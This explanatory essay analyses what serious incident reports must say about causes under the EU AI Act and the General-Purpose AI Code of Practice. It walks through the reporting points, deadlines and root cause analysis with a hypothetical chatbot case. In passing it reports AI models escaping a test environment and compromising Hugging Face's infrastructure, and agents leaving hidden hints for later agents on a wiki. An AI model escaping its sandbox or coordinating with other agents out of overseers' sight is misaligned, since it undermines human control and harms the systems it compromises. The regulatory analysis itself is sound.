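# What serious incident reports must say about causes under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

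## The legal duty to report serious incidents

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU adopted it in 2024 and is phasing it in over several years. It includes rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Companies that supply the most capable of these models must report serious incidents, such as a death to which a model contributed, to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) sets out this duty in more detail. It is a voluntary instrument that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

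The EU AI Act gives little detail on what a company must tell the regulator about the cause of a serious incident. The provision that creates the reporting duty does not contain the word "cause". The Code of Practice gives more detail, but no company has to sign it. Other countries offer little practice for comparison. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

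### Article 55(1)(c) and recital 115

Article 55(1)(c), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document ..." both relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them. Providers must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and "as appropriate" to national authorities.

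Any duty to report causes must therefore come from the words "relevant information". This reading is reasonable because a provider can hardly propose a corrective measure without some view of what went wrong, and the AI Office could hardly judge the measure without knowing that view. But the wording does not specify how deep the analysis of causes must go or what method it must use. Both a one-line statement that a safety filter failed and a long inquiry into why it failed and why nobody noticed are information about the incident.

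Causation does appear in recital 115. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They explain its purpose and guide its interpretation but create no duties themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 115* states that the provider should report if, despite its efforts at prevention, "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Causation here determines whether a report is due, not what the report should explain. This is a little awkward, because the provider needs some idea of the cause before it knows that it has to report, and it may have to investigate to get one.

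The recital's mention of development also matters because some of the best-known incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing their models. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

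Who has the duty depends on how the European Commission's *Article 3* defines "provider" and "systemic risk". A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Systemic risk is a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. A company that integrates a model into its own AI system, and then offers that system or puts it into service, has also placed the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *QA Commissione UE General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). There is an exception for some purely internal uses, but it does not cover models with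 systemic risk.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission can enforce it one year later for new models (from 2 August 2026) and two years later for existing ones (from 2 August 2027), according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The first date fell during a series of incidents. On 31 July 2026, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them on hacking by their models before the public heard of it, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

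The Commission also received a report about DseWiki, a German wiki edited by software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the site to leave results, links and hints for later agents. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, would not say when it had arrived, and added that the Act requires such notifications to be accurate and faithful about the measures they propose. Article 55 also mentions measures, but Regnier did not mention causes in the remarks that ABC Color quotes. Outsiders have little means of finding out what OpenAI wrote about causes, because Article 55(3) places information that the Commission obtains in this way under the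 Act's confidentiality rules.

### Four groups of harm

Under Article 3(49), an incident or a malfunction of an AI system counts as serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights;
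- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the definition, an event's outcome determines whether it is a serious incident. If the same malfunction happens twice, killing someone the first time and harming no one the second, only the first event is a serious incident. The Code's drafters call the second a near miss. A regulator interested in causes would want to hear about both events because they have the same cause.

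The words "directly or indirectly" also affect how much a provider can say about causes. If a model gives a nurse the wrong dose and the nurse administers it, the output led to the harm only through another person's decision, and the provider saw none of what happened on the ward. The longer the chain of causes, the less of it the provider can describe from its own records. Another difficulty is that the definition concerns AI systems, whereas Article 55 concerns companies that supply models. A model is only one component of a system, so the fault may lie in software that another company wrote around it. Lawyers can argue over where the definition stops, and the Code cannot settle the argument because, under its own glossary, the Act's definition prevails over any competing reading.

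### What the Code adds, and for whom

Of the Code's three chapters, only the one on safety and security deals with incidents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists nine kinds of information that companies that sign the Code ("Signatories") will report to the best of their knowledge, from the dates of the incident to a root cause analysis. Signatories also undertake to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents, an obligation that the Act only implies.

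The drafters added their own recital on serious incident reporting. It states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make it easier for companies to be candid, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. The recital also notes that information about what led to an incident tends to be dispersed, and some of it may be gone by the time a company learns of the harm. Signatories therefore have to keep track of relevant information before an incident happens.

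The Code carries less legal weight than its detail suggests. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a European standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that met such a standard would be presumed to comply with the law, whereas adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to Samwald and colleagues. Signatories do gain a simpler relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether Signatories adhere to the Code and will treat those who need time to implement every measure as acting in good faith. A Signatory may withdraw at any time.

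A provider that does not sign the Code must still meet the full duty in Article 55(1)(c). It has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In its FAQ, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code, and warns that such providers may receive more requests for information. The Act does not oblige non-signatories to write a root cause analysis, but a provider whose reports contained nothing of the kind would have to explain the gap. Using the Commission's reporting template could also lead non-signatories to include one. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission published the template on 4 November 2025 as a means of demonstrating compliance with Article 55(1)(c),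 and its fields follow the information that the Code requires.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. At most 22 companies have therefore accepted the commitments on incidents. The number with a current duty to report is certainly smaller, because the Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. It does not identify which of the 21 those are. Meta is not on the list, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories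 released*, reported that it had declined to sign.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

The Act contains another reporting duty with nearly the same name. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which are those in the uses the Act regulates most closely, such as recruitment, to report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The two duties share the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), but different bodies enforce them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office oversees providers of general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover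 the Article 55 duty. Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

Article 73 is more explicit about causes than Article 55. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in ordinary cases no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. It must then investigate without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 55 has no such rule about alterations, and this omission could matter a good deal for general-purpose models, because a provider that retrains or patches its model soon after an incident may unintentionally remove the conditions an investigator would need to reproduce the failure.

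One event can trigger both duties. Suppose a company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's general-purpose model, and the tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. The toolmaker would report under Article 73. The model's provider would report under Article 55(1)(c) if its model has systemic risk and led to the infringement. Each can explain part of what happened, because the toolmaker knows how it configured the tool and the provider knows how it trained the model. Signatories commit to making it easier for downstream companies like the toolmaker to share what they know, by telling them about direct reporting channels.

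If a high-risk AI system is itself a medical device, Article 73(10) limits the provider's report to infringements of fundamental rights. The provider still reports deaths and injuries through the older system for medical devices, which has its own way of recording causes.

### Events, causes and root causes

Neither Article 3 of the Act nor the Code's glossary defines "cause", "contributing factor" or "root cause", although a Signatory needs these terms to write its report. A household accident shows how the terms differ. A tenant starts the washing machine before going to bed. During the night its hose splits, water runs for six hours, and the ceiling of the flat below collapses.

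Each of these is an event, meaning it happened at a particular time and place, and in order they form a chain of events. A cause is an event or condition without which the harm would not have happened. If the hose had held, the ceiling would have held too. A contributing factor made the harm more likely or worse without being its only cause. For example, the tenant was asleep, so the water ran for hours when it might have run for minutes. The root cause is an earlier one that explains why the immediate cause existed. In this case, the hose was fifteen years old and the landlord did not routinely replace hoses. A corrective measure is an action taken to repair the damage or prevent a repetition, such as replacing the hose on this machine or scheduling hose replacements for every flat in the building.

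The root cause depends partly on where the inquiry stops, and the person conducting it has some say in that. Perhaps the landlord had no schedule because the managing agent had cut the maintenance budget, and one can then ask why the agent did that. A landlord may be content to stop at a defective hose, while the manufacturer would rather stop at the landlord ignoring its advice on replacement, and neither has to say anything false.

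A regulator could learn why something went wrong from the provider's own account, from a cause the provider picks from a fixed list, or from an independent investigator who examines the evidence. The Code takes the first approach, with the provider investigating its own incident and describing the causes in its own words. Makers of medical devices in the EU do something similar to the second when they enter standard codes on the Manufacturer Incident Report, the form on which they notify serious incidents. Aviation roughly follows the third, as states investigate aircraft accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation.

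## What a report must contain and when each part is due

A Signatory writes its own account of an incident, but it does not choose the topics. Measure 9.2 of the Safety and Security Chapter lists nine points, and Measure 9.3 sets the dates by which the AI Office must have them. Signatories commit to report "at least" the following, so the list is a minimum:

1. the start and end dates of the incident;
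2. the harm, and the victim or affected group;
3. the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the available material that sets out the model's involvement;
6. what the Signatory has done, or intends to do, in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis;
9. any patterns from post-market monitoring (the monitoring of a model from its release until its withdrawal) that have a plausible connection with the incident.

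Suppose a shop that sells cleaning products runs a customer chatbot on a Signatory's model. On Monday 1 March 2027, a customer asks how to remove limescale, and the chatbot recommends using two products together. The products react and release a toxic gas that permanently damages the customer's lungs.

### Dates, harm and the chain of events

The provider of the model would enter 1 March as the date and the injured customer as the victim. Signatories may give approximate dates when the exact ones are unclear. Neither the measure nor the Code's glossary defines what marks the start or end of an incident, which matters more for long incidents. If the chatbot had kept recommending the mixture until a fix three weeks later, the provider could reasonably give either 1 March or the day of the fix as the end date. The point on harm covers people the incident hurt but not customers who received the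 same advice and ignored it, although the number of those customers would help the AI Office judge whether the failure was rare.

The chain of events is the closest thing to a causal account that the AI Office receives at first, because the root cause analysis comes later. In the chatbot's case, the obvious chain runs from the customer's question to the model's answer, the mixing of the products and the release of gas. But the words "directly or indirectly" leave room for earlier events. These could include the shop rewriting the chatbot's instructions in February so that it would recommend two products to every customer, or the provider releasing an updated model a week before the accident. The measure does not specify how far back the chain must go, so the provider can choose where to start. A chain that begins in February draws attention to the shop or the provider, while one that begins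 with the customer's question makes the customer's failure to read the label look more important.

The measure also does not require a Signatory to state how it knows about each link. The provider may have a log of the question and the answer, but it heard about the bathroom from the shop, which heard about it from the customer. A reader cannot tell which links rest on records and which on hearsay unless the provider explains. The chain also excludes events after the harm, since they did not lead to it. If the shop learned of the accident on 2 March and told the provider only on 10 March, the report would not have to mention the delay, even if other customers were at risk in the meantime.

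### The model and the evidence of its involvement

The Code's entry for the model reads only "the model involved in the serious incident". The exact version matters when investigating causes, because providers change their models often and a failure in one version may not occur in the next. According to the glossary in Samwald and colleagues, "model" refers to the relevant version or versions, as the context requires. Versions can differ in their fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), the tools they can use and the safety measures around them. The chatbot's provider should therefore name the version the shop was using and describe how it was set up.

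However, under the glossary, the word generally covers all the versions that together create the risk when the context is assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A Signatory could therefore try to argue that naming the model family is enough. This seems the weaker reading, since an incident involves particular versions, but the Code does not explicitly rule it out.

This point leaves out some things that shape a model's behaviour, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) and the product that a different company has built around the model. Elsewhere in the Code, Signatories undertake to keep a detailed description of how software incorporates their model, as far as they know, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The glossary limits "model" to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, so the provider would not have to name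 a small separate model that screens the chatbot's answers, even if it had failed to block the advice. That failure should still appear in the root cause analysis.

Signatories provide "a description of material available" rather than the evidence itself. The chatbot's provider could write that it holds the conversation log, the record of what its safety filter did and a message from the shop, and the AI Office would know that these exist without having seen them. This makes sense because conversations with a chatbot contain personal data, and the logs of an incident involving thousands of AI agents would be too large for anyone to read in the first week. A provider with two days to report can also list its evidence much faster than it can prepare it for someone else.

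Because the provider writes the list, the AI Office may never learn of a log that the provider omits. The wording covers material "setting out the model's involvement", so it is unclear whether it includes evidence of other causes, such as the shop's rewritten instructions.

The Commission can demand the logs. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require providers to produce documentation and any additional information needed to demonstrate compliance with their duties, and it can fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, some of them about the safety and monitoring of models. The description of material is most useful as a guide to what to request, provided the AI Office has the staff to follow it up. In a statement that accompanies Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web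 copy of the text, the chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations, but still wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

### Patterns from monitoring

The first report includes the Signatory's response and its recommendations to the authorities (points 6 and 7). The root cause analysis (point 8) comes later, as does the last point, on patterns, which is the only one that covers more than the incident itself.

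Suppose two other customers had received the same advice from the chatbot in February and had written back to ask whether the mixture was safe. Nobody got hurt, so these were near misses and needed no report of their own. If the provider's monitoring had picked up the two conversations, they would belong in the report on the March accident. They would show that the March answer was not a one-off, which would be very useful to a regulator trying to understand its cause.

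The wording limits the requirement to report patterns in three ways. First, Signatories report patterns that they have "detected", so a provider that monitored little has little to report. Second, the words "such as" make near-miss data only an example of what to report, whereas the Code's glossary treats "including" as the start of a list that Signatories must cover as a minimum. Third, the data may be "individual or aggregate", which would allow the provider to state that it found two similar conversations without describing either.

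A more serious limit is that post-market monitoring begins only when a provider places a model on the market. If the provider's own tests before release had produced the same dangerous advice, those results would not count as a pattern under this point. If an unreleased model causes an incident during testing, the provider may have no post-market monitoring of that model.

### What a Signatory may leave out

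Signatories report "to the best of their knowledge", so they do not guarantee that their account is correct. The phrase alone does not oblige them to find out more, but other parts of the Code do. Signatories commit to tracking the nine points as well as reporting them, and to staffing and funding their incident work in proportion to the severity of the incident and the degree of their model's involvement. A provider that had kept no logs could honestly report that it did not know what its chatbot had told the customer, but it would still have to explain why it had not tracked information it had promised to track.

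If a Signatory does not yet have some of the information, it records the gap in its report. act legal explains this as a duty to report what the provider knows, without having to know everything at once. Recording the gap lets the AI Office distinguish a question that is still open from one the Signatory overlooked. The word "yet" fits delayed information better than information that is permanently lost, such as a deleted log, and the measure does not clearly require the Signatory to add that the missing information will never arrive.

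Signatories may redact a report only as far as other Union law requires. EU data protection law might, for example, require the provider to remove the injured customer's name. Commercial sensitivity is not enough on its own, since the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential under Article 78 of the Act. The rule is stricter than the one for the Model Report, the document in which a Signatory explains why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Signatories may also redact a Model Report where national security laws require it, and those could include American laws.

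The last qualifier is that the level of detail will be "appropriate for the severity of the incident". This sensibly saves effort, but severity is a poor guide to how much a regulator can learn. If the customer had needed only a short stay in hospital, the report could be shorter, although the model would have failed for the same reason. One of the Code's recitals instead ties the detail of reporting to the systemic risk. A Signatory that followed the recital would write a detailed report about a mild incident with an alarming cause.

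### The deadlines

Measure 9.3 divides reporting into an initial report, intermediate reports and a final report.

| Report | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Points 1 to 7 |
| Initial: serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | Points 1 to 7 |
| Initial: death of a person | 10 days | Points 1 to 7 |
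| Initial: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Points 1 to 7 |
| Intermediate | At least every four weeks after the initial report, while the incident is unresolved | Updates, plus further points "as available" |
| Final | 60 days after the incident has been resolved | All nine points |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. The deadlines presumably count weekends, because the Code sets some of its other deadlines in "business days" and these in "days". Signatories may miss the initial deadlines "in exceptional circumstances", a phrase the glossary does not define.

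The period for the initial report begins when the Signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. The deadlines also apply if the Signatory suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", so the chatbot's provider would risk missing the deadline if it waited for a laboratory to confirm which gas the customer had inhaled.

Measure 9.1 sets out how Signatories must look for incidents, since a provider that does not look will learn of them and report them late. Signatories consider the Code's example methods for post-market monitoring and review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also tell downstream companies, users and third parties about direct reporting channels "if available", which suggests that a Signatory need not create a channel where none exists.

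If several similar incidents occur within the reporting timelines, the Signatory may cover them in the reports on the first, as long as it meets the first incident's deadlines. A second customer who suffered the same injury on 20 March could appear in the existing report. This saves paperwork and may make a shared cause easier to see, but it could also hide a difference between the cases, such as the second customer having used another shop's chatbot.

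The initial report does not include a root cause analysis. The Signatory adds one to an intermediate report "as available", and only the final report must contain it. The final report is due 60 days after the incident has been resolved, so the deadline for explaining the cause depends on what "resolved" means.

According to the glossary, an incident is resolved once the Signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. No one else has to agree that the measures are sufficient, and they need not have been shown to work. The words "if possible" mean that an incident can be resolved even when the harm is irreversible. The definition does not mention causes, although a provider can hardly mitigate a risk without some idea of where it came from. There is no deadline for resolving an incident.

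### One incident, three timetables

For the chatbot incident, I assume that the provider files each report on the last day allowed and that the shop's message on 10 March is enough to make the provider aware of its model's involvement.

| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The customer inhales the gas. |
| Wednesday 10 March | The shop informs the provider, and the 15 days begin. |
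| Friday 19 March | The provider adds a filter that blocks advice to combine cleaning products. |
| Thursday 25 March | Initial report: points 1 to 7. |
| Thursday 22 April | First intermediate report. |
| Thursday 20 May | Second intermediate report. |
| Tuesday 1 June | The provider releases a retrained version and completes its assessment of the related risks. It considers the incident resolved. |
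| Saturday 31 July | Final report: all nine points, including the root cause analysis. |

On this timetable, the AI Office could wait 152 days after the accident for an explanation. But the provider might consider the filter of 19 March a sufficient corrective measure, provided that it had also assessed the related risks by then. The final report would then be due on 18 May, with no intermediate reports. Or the provider might decide that its assessment was incomplete until it had checked every product built on the model, which took until 1 December. It would then have to submit eight intermediate reports, and the root cause analysis would not be due until 30 January 2028.

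The accident is the same in all three versions, but the deadline for explaining it varies by more than eight months because the 60 days start only when the incident is resolved. Until then, the provider must send updates every four weeks. It is hard to tell whether a provider would prefer an early or a late resolution. A company that already understood the cause would probably want to finish, while one that feared what the analysis would show might prefer to keep sending short updates.

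The law sets a loose time limit. Article 55, like the Code, requires reporting "without undue delay", and the AI Office can send a formal request for information if a report takes too long. Outsiders cannot check whether reports are on time or whether the Office has requested information. According to ABC Color, the Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report on the DseWiki agents.

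### The Commission's template

The Commission's reporting template of 4 November 2025 is available in PDF and Word, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), and the Commission expects it to make reporting more consistent and transparent. In act legal's account of the form, providers supply the same nine items as in Measure 9.2, some of them under shorter names such as "the available evidence". The initial report on the chatbot might look like this:

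| Field | Entry on 25 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | 1 March 2027 |
| Harm and victim | Permanent lung damage to one customer |
| Chain of events | Question about limescale; advice to combine two products; customer mixed them; toxic gas |
| Model involved | Name and version, with the tools and filters in use on 1 March |
| Available evidence | Log of the conversation; filter records; the shop's message of 10 March |
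| Response | New filter since 19 March; retraining planned |
| Recommendation | Warn other shops that run similar chatbots |
| Root cause analysis | Not yet available |
| Patterns from monitoring | Not yet available; search of February conversations under way |

In this report, the provider has announced a remedy but has not yet explained why the model gave the advice, which is consistent with the Code.

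act legal writes that one would expect a clear field for the report's status (initial, intermediate or final), which implies that the template lacks one. The gap is small but awkward. A reader who finds "not yet available" under root cause analysis needs to know whether the report is an early one, in which case the entry is acceptable, or the final one, in which case it is not. The nine points also omit the date on which the Signatory became aware of its model's involvement, although the initial deadline runs from that date. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for both.

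### Changes from the third draft

The nine-point list already appeared in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), four months before the Code was final. The Commission published the draft on 11 March 2025 and invited comments until 30 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on third draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code* (2025). The draft reports that stakeholders broadly agreed that incident reporting was important but wanted clearer deadlines and more clarity on how much evidence triggers a report. The drafters responded by adapting the Article 73 rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose models.

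Several changes between the draft and the final text affect what the AI Office learns about causes. The draft would have required Signatories to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable", and it qualified the root cause analysis in a similar way. The final text drops both qualifications. This probably makes little practical difference, since "to the best of their knowledge" applies to the whole list in both versions, but a Signatory can no longer cite a specific exception for an incomplete chain. The draft also called for the "model version", while the final text calls only for the "model" and leaves the rest to the glossary. The final text also adds a redaction clause.

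The point on patterns changed most from the draft, which covered "any known near-misses" in which a similar serious incident had come close to happening before. The draft was narrower in that it left out other patterns, but broader in that it would have counted a near miss the provider knew about from its own testing. After a summer in which several incidents occurred during tests, the draft wording looks better suited to finding causes.

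The final Code loosened some of the draft's reporting requirements and tightened others. Oliver and colleagues' draft had Signatories report "immediately", with the number of days as an outer limit, and the final measure keeps only the limit. The draft's ten-day deadline applied to "grave harm to a person's physical integrity", while the final one applies to deaths. A provider therefore has 15 days to report an injury such as the customer's lung damage, where the draft might have given it ten. But the final text extends the trigger of reasonable suspicion to every type of harm and makes clear that serious harm to health includes mental harm. It also defines "resolved", which the draft used for the same 60-day deadline but did not define in its glossary. Reviewing media reports and informing third parties of reporting channels, which the draft gave as examples of ways to find incidents, are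 commitments in the final Code.

Under Measure 9.4 of the final Code, Signatories keep documentation of the information they gather for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later, subject to other Union law. The second draft set a retention period of 12 months, which stakeholders found too short, and the third raised it to 36 months. The chatbot's provider would have to keep a final report dated 31 July 2027 until the end of July 2032. The measure applies only to documentation, so it does not oblige the provider to keep a working copy of the model version that gave the advice. Someone who reopened the case in 2030 could read the provider's 2027 conclusions but might not be able to check them by running the same model.

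## What the Code asks for in a root cause analysis

The provider in the chatbot case has until 31 July 2027 to explain the accident to the AI Office. Point 8 of Measure 9.2 in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out, in 41 words, what that explanation must include. A Signatory must give the AI Office "a root cause analysis" and describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind those outputs.

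The Code asks for a root cause analysis "with" a description, which leaves unclear whether the description is the whole analysis or an addition to it. If it is the whole analysis, a provider need only list the model's answer, the customer's question and the filter that missed the answer. If it is an addition, the provider must also explain why these things happened. The second reading fits the term "root cause analysis" better, because a list of facts is not an analysis.

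### The wording of point 8

**Outputs.** The provider must describe "the model's outputs that (directly or indirectly) led to the serious incident". For the chatbot, that is the answer recommending two products. For an AI agent, a program in which a model takes actions as well as writing text, outputs would also include commands, files and messages to other agents. The glossary does not define "outputs", and it is unclear whether the term covers a chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It probably should, since Measure 3.5 lists hidden chains of thought among the things worth monitoring. It is also unclear whether the term covers a failure to produce an output, such as when a model that watches a hospital's alarms stays silent when it should have raised one.

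The provider then describes "the factors that contributed to" the generation of the model's outputs. Read strictly, this covers what made the model produce the answer but not what made the answer harmful. The unventilated bathroom would therefore belong in the chain of events rather than the root cause analysis.

However, the strict reading conflicts with how the Code treats output filters. Point 8 counts failures of mitigations among the factors in generation, and Measure 5.1 gives the filtering of outputs as an example of a mitigation. An output filter only acts once the model has generated something, so "generation" must extend at least until the answer reaches the user. A recital also favours a broad reading, because it has Signatories interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If the shop had deleted a safety warning that used to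 appear under every answer, for example, the deletion would be a factor on the broad reading but not on the strict one.

A Signatory's root cause analysis must cover the model's inputs. These include the customer's question, earlier messages in the conversation, the shop's system prompt and anything the shop's software fetched and passed to the model, such as product descriptions. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can log all of this. If the shop had downloaded the model and run it on its own machines, the provider would have to ask the shop for the inputs.

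**Failures or circumventions of mitigations.** A mitigation fails when it does not work as intended, and it is circumvented when someone finds a way around it, for example with a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. The glossary's definition of "systemic risk mitigations" covers governance measures as well as safety and security measures. Governance measures include clear responsibilities, adequate staff and money, and a healthy risk culture. If nobody at the provider had the job of keeping a filter up to date, that is a failure of a governance mitigation and belongs in the report. Including governance failures is probably the most demanding part of point 8.

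This wording leaves gaps too. A filter against dangerous household mixtures may not be a mitigation for *systemic* risk, in which case its failure is one of the unnamed factors. The wording also does not fit a safeguard that never existed or that the provider had switched off. Appendix 3.3, on testing mitigations, lists "deactivated" alongside circumvented, but point 8 does not. Providers do run models without safeguards, and under Measure 3.5 they give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. If such a version caused an incident, its missing safeguards would be a factor, but the provider would have to think of listing them.

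A sentence after the nine points also requires Signatories to "investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents". This is broader than point 8 because it does not mention outputs or their generation, so it would cover the bathroom and the deleted warning. But its stated aim is to inform the Signatory's own systemic risk assessment. The measure does not clearly require the Signatory to pass on everything it learns, although Commitment 9 covers "relevant information" in general.

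### What the wording leaves open

Point 8 does not specify a method for the root cause analysis. A provider may interview two engineers or run thousands of tests, and it does not have to tell the AI Office which it did.

The Code also sets no standard of proof for the conclusion of a root cause analysis. Its "reasonable likelihood" threshold only determines when a provider must file a report. The provider does not have to say how confident it is in the conclusion, so it could write "The filter missed the answer because it did not know the brand names" on the basis of either a controlled test or an engineer's hunch.

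The Code sets much stricter requirements for model evaluations, the tests a Signatory uses to judge a model's risks. For evaluations during a full risk assessment, it calls for "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary illustrates with large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and repeated runs under different conditions. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. None of these requirements apply to a root cause analysis, even though a provider may well use the same kind of test to find out why an incident happened.

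The root cause analysis partly covers causes inside the company, through governance mitigations. Signatories must also assess their Framework, the document that sets out how they manage systemic risk, when they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate. A serious incident can be such a ground. The assessment covers any failure to follow the Framework and the reasons for it. But Measure 1.4 only requires Signatories to send the AI Office the Framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to request the assessment to get the frankest account of what went wrong inside a company.

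Similarly, the Code specifically covers only some causes in training. Measure 5.1 counts cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse requests as safety mitigations, so a provider would have to report a failure of either. Only the general word "factors" covers other training causes. For example, if the provider had trained the model on customer ratings, and customers had rated longer shopping lists more highly, this would be a factor in the chatbot's answer.

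Finally, nobody outside the company has to check the analysis, although independent external evaluators must test a model before release unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the Signatory has looked for evaluators and found none. Measure 8.1 assigns "managing the response to serious incidents" to the executives who own the risk. Under the measure, a Signatory is presumed to comply if, among other things, these executives run research or product development. The head of product could therefore manage the response to an accident caused by the product. Under the same arrangement, another executive who does not run research or product development monitors risk management, and an internal audit function provides some assurance. The company decides whether either of them reviews a root cause analysis.

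### The case for this design

The drafters explain most of their reasons for leaving so much open in the recitals. One recital calls finding the best methods for making these models safe "an evolving challenge" and welcomes alternatives that work as well or better. A method fixed in July 2025 could have been out of date by the first serious incident report. This is a strong argument against prescribing how to find out why a model wrote what it wrote, since no settled method exists. It is weaker for finding out why a filter failed or why nobody updated it, because engineers have had methods for that for decades.

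The provider also holds most of the evidence. It has the logs, the model version and the staff who built the filter. An outside investigator arriving a month later would depend on the provider for nearly everything, and some of the evidence might be gone. This is a good reason for the provider to do the analysis, but it doesn't justify leaving the analysis unchecked.

A prescribed method could also delay the response to an incident. A provider that has just learned that its chatbot is recommending a toxic mixture should stop the recommendations before studying their cause. But the analysis is not due until the final report, so the need for speed justifies a lack of detail only in the first report.

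Proportionality is also appealing because a full inquiry into every incident would occupy staff who could be preventing the next one. The recitals match the detail of reports to the risk and allow simpler rules for small companies.

The most important argument may be that a provider will write less if it expects its words to be used against it. act legal compares the Code's principle that a report admits no wrongdoing to data-breach notices under the EU's data protection law, where reporting does not automatically lead to sanctions. The European Commission's draft *Reporting Template* (2025) for high-risk systems goes further. Under it, submitting the form does not even represent a conclusion that the AI system "caused or contributed to" the incident. That disclaimer would be odd on a root cause analysis, whose purpose is to reach such a conclusion. The Code's recital more sensibly separates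 cause from blame, but it offers no immunity. A provider that reports a failure of its governance has in effect reported that it fell short of its commitments under the Code.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, which are measurable targets. The drafters wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Reporting was meant to serve some of the purpose of targets. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission's later opinion on the Code noted the lack of indicators but found the reporting commitments adequate for current implementation. The opinion also left the Code open to later adaptation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general-purpose artificial intelligence code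 of practice*.

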